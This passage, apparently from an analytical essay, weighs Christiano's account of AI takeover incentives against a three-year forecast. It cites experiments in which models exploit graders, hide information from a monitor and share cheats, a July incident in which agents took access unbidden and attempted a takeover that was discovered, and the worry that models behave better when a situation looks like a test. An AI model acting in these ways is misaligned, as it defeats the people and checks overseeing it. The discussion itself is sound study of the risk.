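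Christiano's side has an answer to each point. The July agents did not wait for any institution to give them access. Cotra predicted that rates of detected cheating would fall if a company trained away the bad behaviour it could find, whether or not the rest remained. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it less likely that models have learned the test. But this doesn't rule out that a model behaves better whenever a situation looks like a test.

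The experiments support Christiano's account of the incentive much better than they support the three-year forecast. They show models exploiting graders, hiding information from a monitor and sharing cheats with each other. A takeover would require models to keep this up for months against people looking for it, and the one large attempt on record, in July, was discovered.
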